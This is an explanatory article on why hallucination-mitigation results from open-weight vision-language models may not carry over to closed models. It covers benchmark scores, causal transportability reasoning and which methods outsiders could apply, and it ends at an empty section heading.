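# Evaluating hallucination-mitigation methods for closed vision-language models

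## What are hallucinations in vision-language models, and why can some models not be tested?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, to answer questions about them and, experimentally, to read medical scans. VLMs sometimes hallucinate, meaning that their output includes things the image does not support. For example, a caption mentions a bench where there is none, or an answer says a drone has four propellers when the picture shows eight. A mitigation method is any change to a model's training, input, decoding (the procedure that picks the words), internal states or finished output that is intended to reduce hallucination.

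Researchers develop most of these methods on open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does) anyone can download, run and modify. Many of the most capable VLMs are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights and outsiders reach the model through a hosted service or not at all. So a researcher may have good results for a method on several open models but no results on the closed model people want to fix. That closed model is the target model of a claim, and an open-weight model tested in its place is a proxy model.

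### How a model turns an image into text

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the three parts of a typical VLM. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. An alignment network, often called the connector, converts those lists into a form that a language model can take in alongside words. The language model then processes them together with the question and produces the answer. Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately, connect them by training on pairs of images and captions, and then fine-tune the result on questions and instructions about particular images. The language model has therefore already learned strong statistical patterns in which words follow which before it receives any images.

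The answer comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At step $t$ the model has the image $v$, the question $x$ and the tokens it has produced so far, $y_{<t}$. From these it computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for every token $k$ in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y_t = k \mid v, x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

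Suppose the text so far is "a plate of broccoli and a", and only three tokens can come next: "fork" with a logit of 2, "carrot" with 1 and "spoon" with 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoding procedure either takes the most likely token or draws one at random, then adds it to the text. If it adds "fork", every later word depends on that choice, even if the picture contains no fork. We can't tell from the logit of 2 how much of it came from the image and how much from patterns in English sentences about plates.

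### Where the unsupported content comes from

The fork example comes from a real caption, written by an older captioning model. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) traced the error with two helper models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. The image-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text-only model predicted fork, spoon and bowl. Across the captioning models studied, those that hallucinated more also tended to make mistakes like the text-only model's. Li and colleagues found a related pattern in early VLMs, where about half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common objects in MSCOCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs that developers had used to build much of the training data.

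Weak perception is the other main source, and it can be impossible to tell which of the two caused a particular wrong answer. The example of the drone with eight propellers comes from *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). A model that answers "four" may be unable to count the propellers, or it may be relying on a misleading remark in the question or on the fact that drones usually have four. To separate these causes, *VTK-Bench* tests 11 open models on 300 samples in which the image, the accompanying text and common knowledge each point to a different answer. The models' answers followed common knowledge in 18.2 to 52.1 percent of cases and the misleading text in 1.8 to 39.6 percent. In the Qwen3-VL family, errors that followed the text fell from 39.6 percent at 2 billion parameters to 6.5 percent at 32 billion, while errors that followed common knowledge fell only from 42.5 to 29.6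 percent.

These rates come from deliberately contrived conflicts, so they give little evidence of how often a model hallucinates on ordinary photographs. The test also required each model to pass two checks before the conflict questions: answering correctly when image, text and common knowledge all agreed, and giving the common-sense answer with no image. A model could pass both without using an image. If it could not count to eight and fell back on the common-sense answer of four, its mistake would be classed as a common-knowledge error, so that category probably includes a fair number of errors caused by weak perception.

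Perception remains a problem in current models. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, 53 percent of 8,573 labeled failures from 24 models were due to perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026) compares proprietary and open-source models. Before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was added, all eight models in the comparison failed 16 percent of the items in all three runs, and 62 percent of the counting items.

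The two sources also interact. The causes collected in *ReactBench* (2026) include a strong language model overpowering a weaker vision encoder, and attention to the image fading as the output gets longer. In *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models*, Seth, Manocha and Agarwal (2024) measured attention in the open model LLaVA-1.5 and found that the image received almost none while the model answered their trick questions. They then replaced the image with random noise. LLaVA-1.5 correctly denied that an object was present 69 percent of the time when asked to locate it, but 10 percent of the time when asked to imagine the scene without it, a question that assumes the object is there. A method that reduces the influence of expectations learned from text might help with such errors, but it cannot restore detail that the vision encoder never captured.

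### CHAIR, POPE and AMBER

Most of the evidence on mitigation methods comes as scores on a few standard tests. The oldest is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced for captions. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In their example, the caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the picture has no bench. One of the three objects named is not in the picture, so CHAIR$_i$ is 0.33. CHAIR$_s$ is 1 because the only caption contains an invented object. A program counts the objects by matching the caption's nouns, using a list of synonyms, to the 80 kinds of object annotated in MSCOCO, so it misses invented objects of any other kind. The score also depends on the wording of the request.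 When Li and colleagues asked the first LLaVA model for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its captions grew by about two fifths and its CHAIR$_i$ rose from 10.5 to 18.8 percent.

POPE, proposed partly for that reason, replaces captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half the questions are about objects in the image and half are about absent ones. The absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common in the whole collection ("popular"), or because they often appear with objects in the image ("adversarial"). For example, a model might be asked about five present objects and five absent ones, and answer "yes" for all five present objects and three of the absent ones.

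- Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 7 out of 10.
- Precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, is 5 out of 8.
- Recall, the share of present objects that get a "yes", is 5 out of 5.
- The share of "yes" answers is 8 out of 10, where the images warrant 5.

The excess in the last line is a yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" more often than the images warrant (or, in other models, less often). This bias is separate from a model's ability to tell present objects from absent ones. MultiModal-GPT, an early open model, answered "yes" to every adversarial question. This gave it 50 percent accuracy, perfect recall, and an F1 score of 66.7 without any use of the image. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and many papers report it as their main result. Accuracy also depends on how the absent objects are chosen. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, scored 88.7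 percent with random objects and 74.4 percent with adversarial ones.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines both kinds of task on 1,004 images. It uses four scores for free descriptions. Suppose annotators have marked a dog, a sofa, a carpet and a lamp in a photograph, and a model's description mentions a dog, a sofa and a cat. CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the photograph, is 1/3. Cover, the share of marked objects that the description mentions, is 2/4. Hal is 1 because the description contains at least one hallucination; over many images, it is the percentage of descriptions that contain one. Cog counts only hallucinated objects that are on a list of those the annotators judged a model likely to hallucinate in that scene, so it is 1/3 if the cat is on the list and 0 if not.

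Cover measures informativeness, the share of the objects in an image that the answer mentions. The other scores are easy to misread without it, because a model that names fewer things has fewer chances to be wrong. In the 2023 comparison, OpenAI's closed model GPT-4V had the lowest CHAIR of nine models (4.6 percent) and the highest Cover (67.1 percent), yet 30.7 percent of its descriptions contained an error. The open model Qwen-VL made errors in fewer of its descriptions (23.6 percent) but mentioned only 49.4 percent of the objects. For this reason, *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) pairs every hallucination score with an informativeness score when comparing methods.

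Two differences in how scores are computed can confuse readers who compare papers. AMBER computes CHAIR for each image and then averages, whereas the original pools all objects from all captions, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. If one caption names a single, invented object and another names nine real ones, the pooled figure is 10 percent and the average is 50 percent. In its yes/no part, AMBER computes precision and recall for the answer "no", whereas POPE computes them for "yes". Because the open model mPLUG-Owl tends to answer "yes", its recall is above 99 percent on POPE but only 9.4 percent on AMBER's questions about the existence of objects.

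### Levels of access

How much an outsider can test depends on what the developer exposes.

| Access | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model locally, retrain it, read and change its internal states, alter its decoding |
| Logits | Read the scores or probabilities of possible next tokens, often only the top few |
| Text only | Send images and questions, read the finished answer |
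| None | Read what the developer publishes about the model |

The second row covers a range of access levels. Lu and colleagues, for example, asked for the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens at the answer position. These show whether "four" was narrowly or clearly the most likely answer, but they are far from the full list of scores over the vocabulary. Access also depends on who is using the model and when. Google's own engineers, for example, can do everything in the first row with Gemini.

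### Why the result on the target is missing

Researchers sometimes cannot test a model because its developer restricts access to it. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, 2026 and made it available first to a subset of cybersecurity defenders, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). They got access through the Fairwind Program, which Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, had introduced in September as a limited-access program for governments and trusted partners. A hallucination researcher outside that group could not have tested even a reworded prompt on Carbon. About two weeks later, Google opened the model to subscribers of its Ultra plan and to paying developers, as The Free Press Journal's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search* reported. Because access can change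 this quickly, a claim that a model cannot be tested needs a date.

When a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can test new methods on it. Researchers can extend the 2023 AMBER comparison to a new method on GPT-4V only while OpenAI serves that same model. The comparison also included LLaVA-1.5, whose files researchers can keep and run themselves, and Fazli and colleagues were still testing methods on it in 2026.

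In other cases the model is available, but researchers may not be free to send it the images. PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, distributes a large set of chest X-rays called MIMIC-CXR to credentialed researchers. Its data use agreement forbids them to share the data with third parties, including through a provider's API, according to PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025). PhysioNet strongly recommends running models locally, and allows cloud services only if the researcher can verify that the provider does not retain the data, train on it or let employees look at it. An earlier notice, *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), suggested specific services from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, but the 2025 text endorses none. Whether a hospital laboratory can test a hosted model on these X-rays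 may therefore depend on its contract with the provider. The restriction is specific to this collection. Seth and colleagues ran the closed model Gemini and ten open models on chest X-rays from a different source, the US National Institutes of Health.

The last case is the most common in mitigation research and the easiest to miss, because people can still use the target model. Measuring a method's effect means comparing the same model with and without the method. Outsiders with text-only access can measure the model without it, but they can't run a method that needs weights or logits. *Mitigating Image Captioning Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method. For each image, the method adjusts about 0.003 percent of the model's weights over five rounds of feedback from a separate scoring model, then resets them. On AMBER, the share of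 descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4 to 30.8 percent for LLaVA and from 38.2 to 31.6 percent for InstructBLIP. LLaVA's coverage also fell, from 51.0 to 49.9 percent.

All eight of the "without" figures that Zhao and colleagues print for the two models are identical to those Wang and colleagues published in 2023. This suggests that Zhao and colleagues reused the baseline instead of rerunning it. If so, part of the gain could come from other settings, such as the beam search (a decoding procedure that tracks several candidate sentences at once) that their method uses.

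The same table from 2023 lists a rate of 30.7 percent for GPT-4V without mitigation, but no rate with it. People usually argue instead that a method that works on open models should also help the closed one. LLaVA's rate fell by 15 percent of its starting value and InstructBLIP's by 17 percent, and the same proportions would bring GPT-4V down to about 25 or 26 percent. Only the starting rate in that forecast was measured on GPT-4V, and the expected reduction comes from two open models with 7 billion parameters each.

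## What must be true for an effect seen in open models to hold in a closed one?

The forecast of 25 or 26 percent for GPT-4V is a claim about a method's effect on that model. For a target model $T$, a named set of tasks and a named way of scoring them, the effect of a method is

$$\Delta_T = S_T(\text{with the method}) - S_T(\text{without it})$$

If $S$ is a hallucination rate, a negative $\Delta_T$ is an improvement.

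A claim that an effect will hold in a closed model should name the tasks and the score, because the sign of the effect can depend on them. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) gives POPE results for the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without VDD-None, an earlier decoding method. With VDD-None, overall accuracy fell from 85.13 to 84.51 percent while F1 rose from 83.64 to 85.55. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points when the absent objects were random and fell by 4.4 points when they were adversarial. Because half of POPE's questions are about present objects, accuracy and F1 together imply that the share of adversarial questions answered "yes" rose from about 42 to 61 percent. A forecast that VDD-None will help a closed model could hardly be proved wrong unless it specified the score and the type of question.

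### Four claims

Someone who writes that a method would also help a closed model may mean any of these:

1. Anyone with the right access could apply the method to the target and get usable answers.
2. The method would lower the target's hallucination rate on the named tasks.
3. It would lower the rate by a stated amount, such as five percentage points.
4. Users would be better off with it, after counting lost detail, extra cost and delay.

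Each claim can be true while the next is false. Visual contrastive decoding, for example, takes the scores a model gives each possible next token with the original image and subtracts the scores it gives with a distorted image. It runs on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it lowered overall accuracy from 85.13 to 84.21 percent in the same POPE comparison. Zhao and colleagues' method lowered LLaVA's hallucination rate but also reduced its coverage somewhat, so even a measured reduction in hallucination does not establish the fourth claim.

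Stronger claims about a closed model need stronger evidence. In *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, the philosopher Khosrowi (2021) analyses how economists carry results from one population to another, and points out that predicting the size of an effect generally takes stronger assumptions than predicting that there will be one. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, separates "it works somewhere", "it works in general" and "it will work for us", and shows two development economists mixing all three in a single sentence. Good results on three open models show that a mitigation method works somewhere, but a hospital deciding whether to pay for it on a closed model needs to know whether it will work for that hospital.

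### What carries over from one model to another

Sometimes researchers want to transfer a finished artefact, such as a steering vector, to a closed model. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal states to push its output in some direction. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026), a vector optimized on a single image and its caption reduced hallucinations on 500 other images. That result only shows transfer between images. A vector fits only internal states of the same length, and even where the length matches, there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same direction for the same thing. A prompt, by contrast, can be used unchanged with any VLM.

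The best settings for a method can differ between models. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* steers a range of a model's layers (the successive stages of its computation). On POPE's adversarial questions, steering worked best when it started at layer 12 in LLaVA and at about layer 9 in Qwen. Starting at layer 0 in LLaVA reduced F1 to 59.24, while LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 82.07 without steering. A badly chosen setting can therefore lower F1 by much more than the method improves it.

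Because the researchers chose the layers separately for each model, good results on both would support the general method of steering some middle layers and searching for the best ones, but would be weak evidence for any fixed setting. Outsiders can't run that search on a closed model, so a claim that the method would work there is a claim about what the developer would find after tuning it. The weakest claim that can carry over is the general finding that steering from the middle layers works better than steering from the first. A developer might find that useful, but it doesn't provide a number for any particular model.

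### Support factors

Why would the same recipe do more for one model than for another? Cartwright's answer starts from a simple equation for how an outcome $Y$ comes about in an individual case $u$:

$$Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)$$

$X$ is the treatment, $W$ collects the other causes that add to the outcome, and $b$ is how much the treatment contributes in that case. A randomized trial estimates the average of $b$. The value of $b$ can vary from case to case because it represents everything else that has to be in place for the treatment to act, which Cartwright calls the support factors. Depending on how these factors combine, the treatment can be powerful, useless or harmful. The average therefore carries over to a new population only if every combination is as common there as in the study, or by numerical accident.

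Her main case is a nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that combined food for children with education for their mothers. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programs. After six years of a program modeled on it in Bangladesh, malnutrition was as common in program areas as elsewhere, although caregivers in those areas knew more about nutrition. Families had often given the child the program's food instead of the usual meal, which went to someone else. Men did the shopping, and in many joint households the mother-in-law ran the kitchen. The principle "extra food plus knowledge in whoever controls the food improves a child's nutrition" may well hold in both places, but the program's food counted as extra food only in Tamil Nadu.

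Mitigation methods can also fail in a closed model if their assumptions don't hold there. Contrastive decoding adds noise to the image to remove the visual evidence, so that the model's scores reflect what it expects from text alone. It then subtracts those scores from the scores for the original image. If a closed model's vision encoder is strong enough to recognize a bench through the noise, the subtraction would lower the score for "bench" even though the image contains one.

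Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, give a procedure for answering this kind of question. For every step between a policy and its outcome, they list the support factors the step needs to work, whatever could stop or weaken it, and possible safeguards. Their example is a tax on sugary drinks, which can reduce purchases through price only if shoppers notice that the price has gone up. In one case the tax had less effect because manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the drinks and raised prices less. Similarly, a mitigation method might remove fewer errors from a closed VLM if the developer has already trained the model against them.

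Most VLMs share the same basic design, so one could object that models have more in common than villages do. Cartwright quotes the economists Angrist and Pischke, who expect differences between populations to be limited enough for past results to be informative. She replies with the example of three toasters that do the same job with different insides. She accepts that two systems may share a structure, but she wants evidence for it in each case. For a closed model, the company holds much of that evidence.

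### The transport formula

If researchers know which factor changes the effect, and how common it is in the target, they can correct for it. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out when such a correction is valid. They complain that the literature lists many "threats" to generalization but few "licensing assumptions", conditions that would justify generalizing if they held. They say this is because listing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption invites attack.

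In their opening example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, then

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

- $P^*(y \mid do(x))$ is the result they want, the probability of outcome $y$ in New York if everyone there received treatment $x$. The asterisk marks the target population, and $do(x)$ means that someone sets the treatment, as opposed to observing people who chose it.
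- $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ is the probability of the outcome under treatment within age group $z$. It comes from the trial in Los Angeles.
- $P^*(z)$ is the share of New Yorkers in age group $z$, which takes only a census.
- The sum adds up the age groups, giving each its New York weight.

A test on an open model can estimate how well a method removes each kind of error, and a study of the closed model's ordinary answers can estimate how common each kind is. Suppose a method removes 40 percent of the errors caused by text expectations, such as reporting a fork because one usually comes with a plate, and 5 percent of those caused by poor perception. If those rates held in the closed model, the share of all errors removed would depend on how common each kind is in its answers.

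| Per 100 answers | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from text expectations | 15 | 1 |
| Errors from perception | 5 | 5 |
| Errors the method removes | 6 + 0.25 = 6.25 | 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 |
| Reduction | 31% of 20 | 11% of 6 |

To get this from the formula, let $z$ be whether the model, without the method, answers a question correctly, errs from text expectations, or errs from perception. With the method, the probabilities of an error in these three groups are 0, 0.60 and 0.95. The closed model's weights are 0.94, 0.01 and 0.05, so its new error rate is $0 + 0.006 + 0.0475 = 0.0535$, or 5.35 errors per 100 answers instead of 6.

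Applying the open model's 31 percent reduction directly to the closed model would predict 1.9 fewer errors, nearly three times too many. Subtracting the 6.25 errors avoided in the open model would give the closed model a negative number of errors. If the method requires a second pass through the model for every answer, it is also much less efficient on the closed model, needing about 154 extra passes per error avoided, compared with 16 on the open model.

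Some evidence suggests that real methods are this selective. *HACK* (2025) sorts the hallucinations of text-only language models by whether the model had the relevant knowledge. Steering brought improvements of up to 33 percent where the model had the knowledge and minimal ones where it didn't. Missing knowledge in a text model differs from poor perception in a VLM, so those figures can't be used in the example, but they make a gap as large as the one between 40 and 5 percent more plausible.

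### What the sum takes for granted

*Demonstrating transportability of real-world evidence* (2026), written for bodies that assess medical technologies, gives a current list of what such corrections require: internal validity of the original study, consistency, positivity and conditional exchangeability. In the example, these requirements correspond roughly to the first four rows below, and the last two rows are also part of the sum.

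| Assumption | Can an outsider check it on the closed model? |
|---|---|
| The method really removes 40 and 5 percent in the open model (internal validity) | No need: the test is on the open model |
| Both models get the same method, equally well tuned (consistency) | No |
| The open model makes every kind of error the closed one makes (positivity) | Partly, from the closed model's answers |
| Within each kind, the method removes the same share in both models (conditional exchangeability) | No |
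| The method turns no correct answers into errors | No |
| The closed model's errors really split 1 to 5 | Partly, from its answers |

Small mistakes in these rows matter more when the closed model makes few errors. If the true split is 3 to 3, the method removes 1.35 errors, a reduction of 22.5 percent, which is twice the forecast. Sorting errors by cause is hard even on open models with a test built for it, like that of Lu and colleagues. A later section covers what researchers can learn from outside about the errors of current closed models.

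The removal rates are a bigger problem. A developer that has trained away most text-driven errors may have left the ones that are hardest to remove. If the method removes only 10 percent of those, the reduction is 6 percent. Or suppose the method introduces one new error per 100 answers in both models. The open model still improves, from 20 errors to 14.75, but the closed model gets worse, from 6 to 6.35. This is realistic, because *HACK* found that steering one internal component, the residual stream, significantly degraded factual accuracy.

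If both removal rates hold in the closed model and the method adds no errors, the reduction lies between 5 and 40 percent whatever the mix of errors. A researcher could therefore claim that the method lowers hallucination without knowing the mix, but would need to know it to claim a reduction of 11 percent.

### Proxies, side effects and unknown causes

Reweighting by the wrong variable can be worse than not reweighting. In a second example from Pearl and Bareinboim, researchers have no data on age, so they use language skills as a proxy. If New Yorkers learn the language younger and the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without correction. If New Yorkers are older, it may need correction. The data on language skills look the same in both cases, so researchers must know why the cities differ to choose the right formula. A benchmark score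 is a similar proxy for a VLM's mix of errors. Two models with the same POPE accuracy may make mistakes for different reasons and respond differently to the same method.

A different formula applies when the treatment changes $z$. Suppose $z$ is the length of a description, and the method makes descriptions shorter. The right weights are then $P^*(z \mid do(x))$, the distribution of lengths the closed model would produce with the method running. Nobody outside the company can observe that distribution. Pearl and Bareinboim show that, in some cases, data on people in the target population who chose to take the treatment can replace the missing experiment. No such data exist for a closed model on which nobody has run the method.

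Selection diagrams show the causes of an outcome as arrows, with a special marker wherever two populations might differ. Leaving out a marker is a substantive assumption that this part works the same way in both populations. If every variable has a marker, no finding carries over from one population to the other. A diagram for a closed VLM would need markers on the vision encoder, the training data, any hidden instructions, and any filter the provider applies to the output.

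*Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* (2019) objects that reweighting works only if it accounts for every cause of the outcome whose distribution differs between the populations, and that researchers are unlikely to know all of these causes, let alone measure them. Pearl and Bareinboim concede much of this. Their method requires enough background knowledge to say where two populations may differ. They also describe their results as a worst case, because they let any variable change the effect. Assuming that certain variables don't interact with the treatment would allow more findings to carry over.

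Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, notes that populations can differ in how common a factor is, in how strongly it acts, or in whether the causal connection exists at all. Reweighting corrects only for how common it is. For example, extra lessons might help students in one school system but hurt them in another, where classmates stigmatize anyone who needs them. A forecast that assumes the lessons help would be wrong in the second system even if it used the right number of students taking them. In the VLM example, the 1-to-5 split describes how common each error is, while the untestable rows of the table mostly concern how the method acts.

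### The extrapolator's circle

Checking those rows properly would mean running the method on the closed model, which would make the forecast unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*. We extrapolate only when we can't study the target fully, but showing that the studied system resembles the target in the relevant ways seems to require the knowledge we lack. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book with research on language models in mind.

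One easy approach is to assume that two systems are similar unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, which Steel calls simple induction. The problem, Trott points out, is that the less we know about either system, the fewer differences we can name and the better justified the extrapolation looks. For VLMs, forecasts would therefore look most secure for the models whose developers disclose least.

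Steel proposes comparative process tracing, which involves working out the stages by which a cause produces its effect in the studied system, then comparing the two systems only at the stages where an important difference is likely. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments that presents the same idea, requires any such account to justify extrapolation despite relevant differences and with limited information about the target.

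His main case is aflatoxins, poisons from mold that cause cancer in rats but had no such effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins got more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes it too, so it was unclear whether humans respond more like rats or mice. Researchers compared how the three species break down the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but the second made the poison harmless very effectively only in mice. Human cells in the laboratory also had DNA damage similar to that in cells from living rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model for humans without deliberately exposing people to the poison.

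Comparisons are most informative at a late stage in the chain that the whole effect must pass through, because any important earlier difference will show up there. For contrastive decoding, that stage is the scores after the subtraction. Researchers can read those scores in an open model, but they don't exist for a closed model with text-only access, because no outside researcher has done the subtraction.

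Khosrowi argues that this is a general limit. In the aflatoxin case, both exposure and cancer had already occurred in humans, and the question was whether the exposure caused the cancer. Policy forecasts concern treatments that nobody has tried in the target. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they would do the same in another, where some people might use them for fishing. Until people there have nets, data on the region's malaria can't show how they would use them. A claim about how a method would affect a closed model it hasn't been tried on is the same kind of forecast.

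He does see ways to make progress. Researchers can test part of the chain separately, for instance by trying the insecticide on mosquitoes from the new region, and they can ask people there what they would do with a net. The first approach also applies to VLMs, since anyone who can send images to a closed model can distort a picture and see whether the answers shift toward the object one would expect. This checks one support factor of contrastive decoding without running the method, but it doesn't show what the subtraction would do.

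Khosrowi (2021) discusses another reply, made by Marcellesi. On this view, theories of extrapolation only state the conditions under which an inference is valid, and collecting evidence that those conditions hold is a separate job. Khosrowi accepts this division but thinks a theory is still at fault if the evidence it requires would answer the question by itself, because the original experiment would then be redundant.

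He also treats the circle as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the conclusion would change if the original experiment had come out differently, and how much confidence the experiment adds. Suppose an outsider has good evidence that a closed model makes only one text-driven error per 100 answers. A method that acts only on those errors can then remove at most one error per 100 answers, however well it did on open models. The open-model results only help estimate where between zero and one the reduction would fall.

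## Which mitigation methods could work on a closed model at all?

Anyone with an account can run some mitigation methods on the closed model and measure the results, so the extrapolator's circle doesn't arise for those methods. Only the developer can run and measure the others. Which group a method belongs to depends mostly on which part of the process it changes.

| What the method changes | Example | Access the example needs | Who could run it on a closed model |
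|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Preference optimization | Weights | The developer |
| Decoding | Visual contrastive decoding | Scores for possible next tokens, and control over which one comes next | The developer, and in a few cases a user |
| Internal states | Attention reweighting, steering vectors | Weights | The developer |
| Input | Instructions, marks on the image | Text only | Any user |
| Finished output | Checking and rewriting | Text only | Any user |
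| Decision to answer | Declining when repeated answers disagree | Text only | Any user |

The access column describes the examples. Some methods in the last two rows need more than text.

### Training on pairs of answers

Preference optimization changes the model's weights. In a common version, direct preference optimization, researchers collect pairs of answers to the same question $x$ about the same image $v$. One answer, $y^+$, is faithful to the image and the other, $y^-$, contains a hallucination. They then adjust the weights to reduce this loss:

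$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid v,x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid v,x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid v,x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid v,x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained produces the whole answer, and $\pi_0$ is that probability for a frozen copy of the original model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the original. Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the faithful answer and halves that of the hallucinated one, the loss falls to 0.22 (with $\beta = 1$).

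Methods differ mainly in where the preference pairs come from. Wu, Zhang and Song (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, mention RLHF-V, which uses people's corrections to individual segments of an answer, and Re-Align, which builds pairs with the help of retrieved images. They say such training brings stable gains but needs a lot of data and computing, and that the trained models sometimes do worse than the originals on general tasks.

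Only someone who holds the weights can run this update. A provider could let customers upload pairs and train a private copy on them, but the result would apply only to that copy. Outsiders can also publish their pairs for the developer to use. However, pairs built from LLaVA's mistakes may not improve a closed model much if it rarely makes those mistakes.

### Contrastive decoding and its cut-off

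Visual contrastive decoding changes how the model picks each token without changing its weights. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gradually added noise to a picture of a black banana among other fruit. The probability of "black" fell, and the model came to favor "yellow" and "green". With noised photographs, models were also more likely to invent common objects and objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. The scores for a noised image therefore roughly indicate what the model would predict without a clear image.

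At every step, the method runs the model twice with the same question and the same text so far, once with the original image and once with the noised one. It then combines the two scores for each token $k$:

$$z_{cd}(k) = (1+a)\,z(k \mid \text{image}) - a\,z(k \mid \text{noised image})$$

With $a = 0$, this is ordinary decoding. Leng and colleagues use $a = 1$, which adds to each score however much the clear image raised it.

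The subtraction can promote absurd tokens, because a token with a low score for the original image may have an even lower one for the noised image. A cut-off prevents this. The method only considers tokens whose probability with the original image is at least a fraction $b$ of the top token's:

$$p(k \mid \text{image}) \geq b \cdot \max_j\, p(j \mid \text{image})$$

The default is $b = 0.1$. Take the caption "a plate of broccoli and a" again, with made-up scores for the noised image and one more candidate token:

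| Next token | Score, original image | Score, noised image | Combined score ($a=1$) | Probability, original image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.66 |
| carrot | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.24 |
| spoon | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.09 |
| zebra | −3 | −9 | 3 | 0.004 |

The cut-off excludes tokens with a probability below 0.066. This removes "zebra", which would otherwise be chosen, so "carrot" replaces "fork".

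The cut-off also limits what the method can fix. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) points out that, with the cut-off in place, the contrast matters only when the model is not confident. If $b = 0.1$ and the top token has more than 91 percent of the probability, the others share less than 9 percent, so none can reach the cut-off of a tenth of the top token's probability. A closed model that gives a wrong "yes" a probability of 95 percent would still answer "yes", whatever the value of $a$.

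Leng and colleagues tested contrastive decoding on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, using language models of about 7 billion parameters, and reported gains of up to 7.4 F1 points on POPE. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that contrastive decoding does not reduce object hallucination. According to *ClearSight* (2025), the second pass also makes the model much slower, and subtracting the model's language-based expectations makes the text less coherent. *Mask What Matters* (2026) keeps the formula but removes the most salient visual evidence instead of adding noise. That might suit a closed model whose vision encoder is strong enough to recognize an object, such as a bench, through the noise.

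### How much of this a user could do

Users as well as developers can apply contrastive decoding when a hosted service returns the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, as some do. With log-probabilities for both images, users can do the subtraction without the logits, because a log-probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, and that constant doesn't affect the result.

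For a yes/no question, this takes two requests. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 with the original image and 0.8 with the noised one. With $a = 1$, each answer's combined probability is proportional to its squared probability with the original image, divided by its probability with the noised one. That gives $0.36/0.8 = 0.45$ for "yes" and $0.16/0.2 = 0.8$ for "no". After rescaling, "no" has a probability of 0.64, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

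Longer answers are harder because the user has to make the model continue from the chosen text after each token, once with each image. A description of 100 tokens would take 200 requests, and the service would have to let users write the beginning of the model's answer. The lists of top tokens may also be too short when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, because more tokens can then pass the cut-off than the lists include.

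### Attention reweighting and steering vectors

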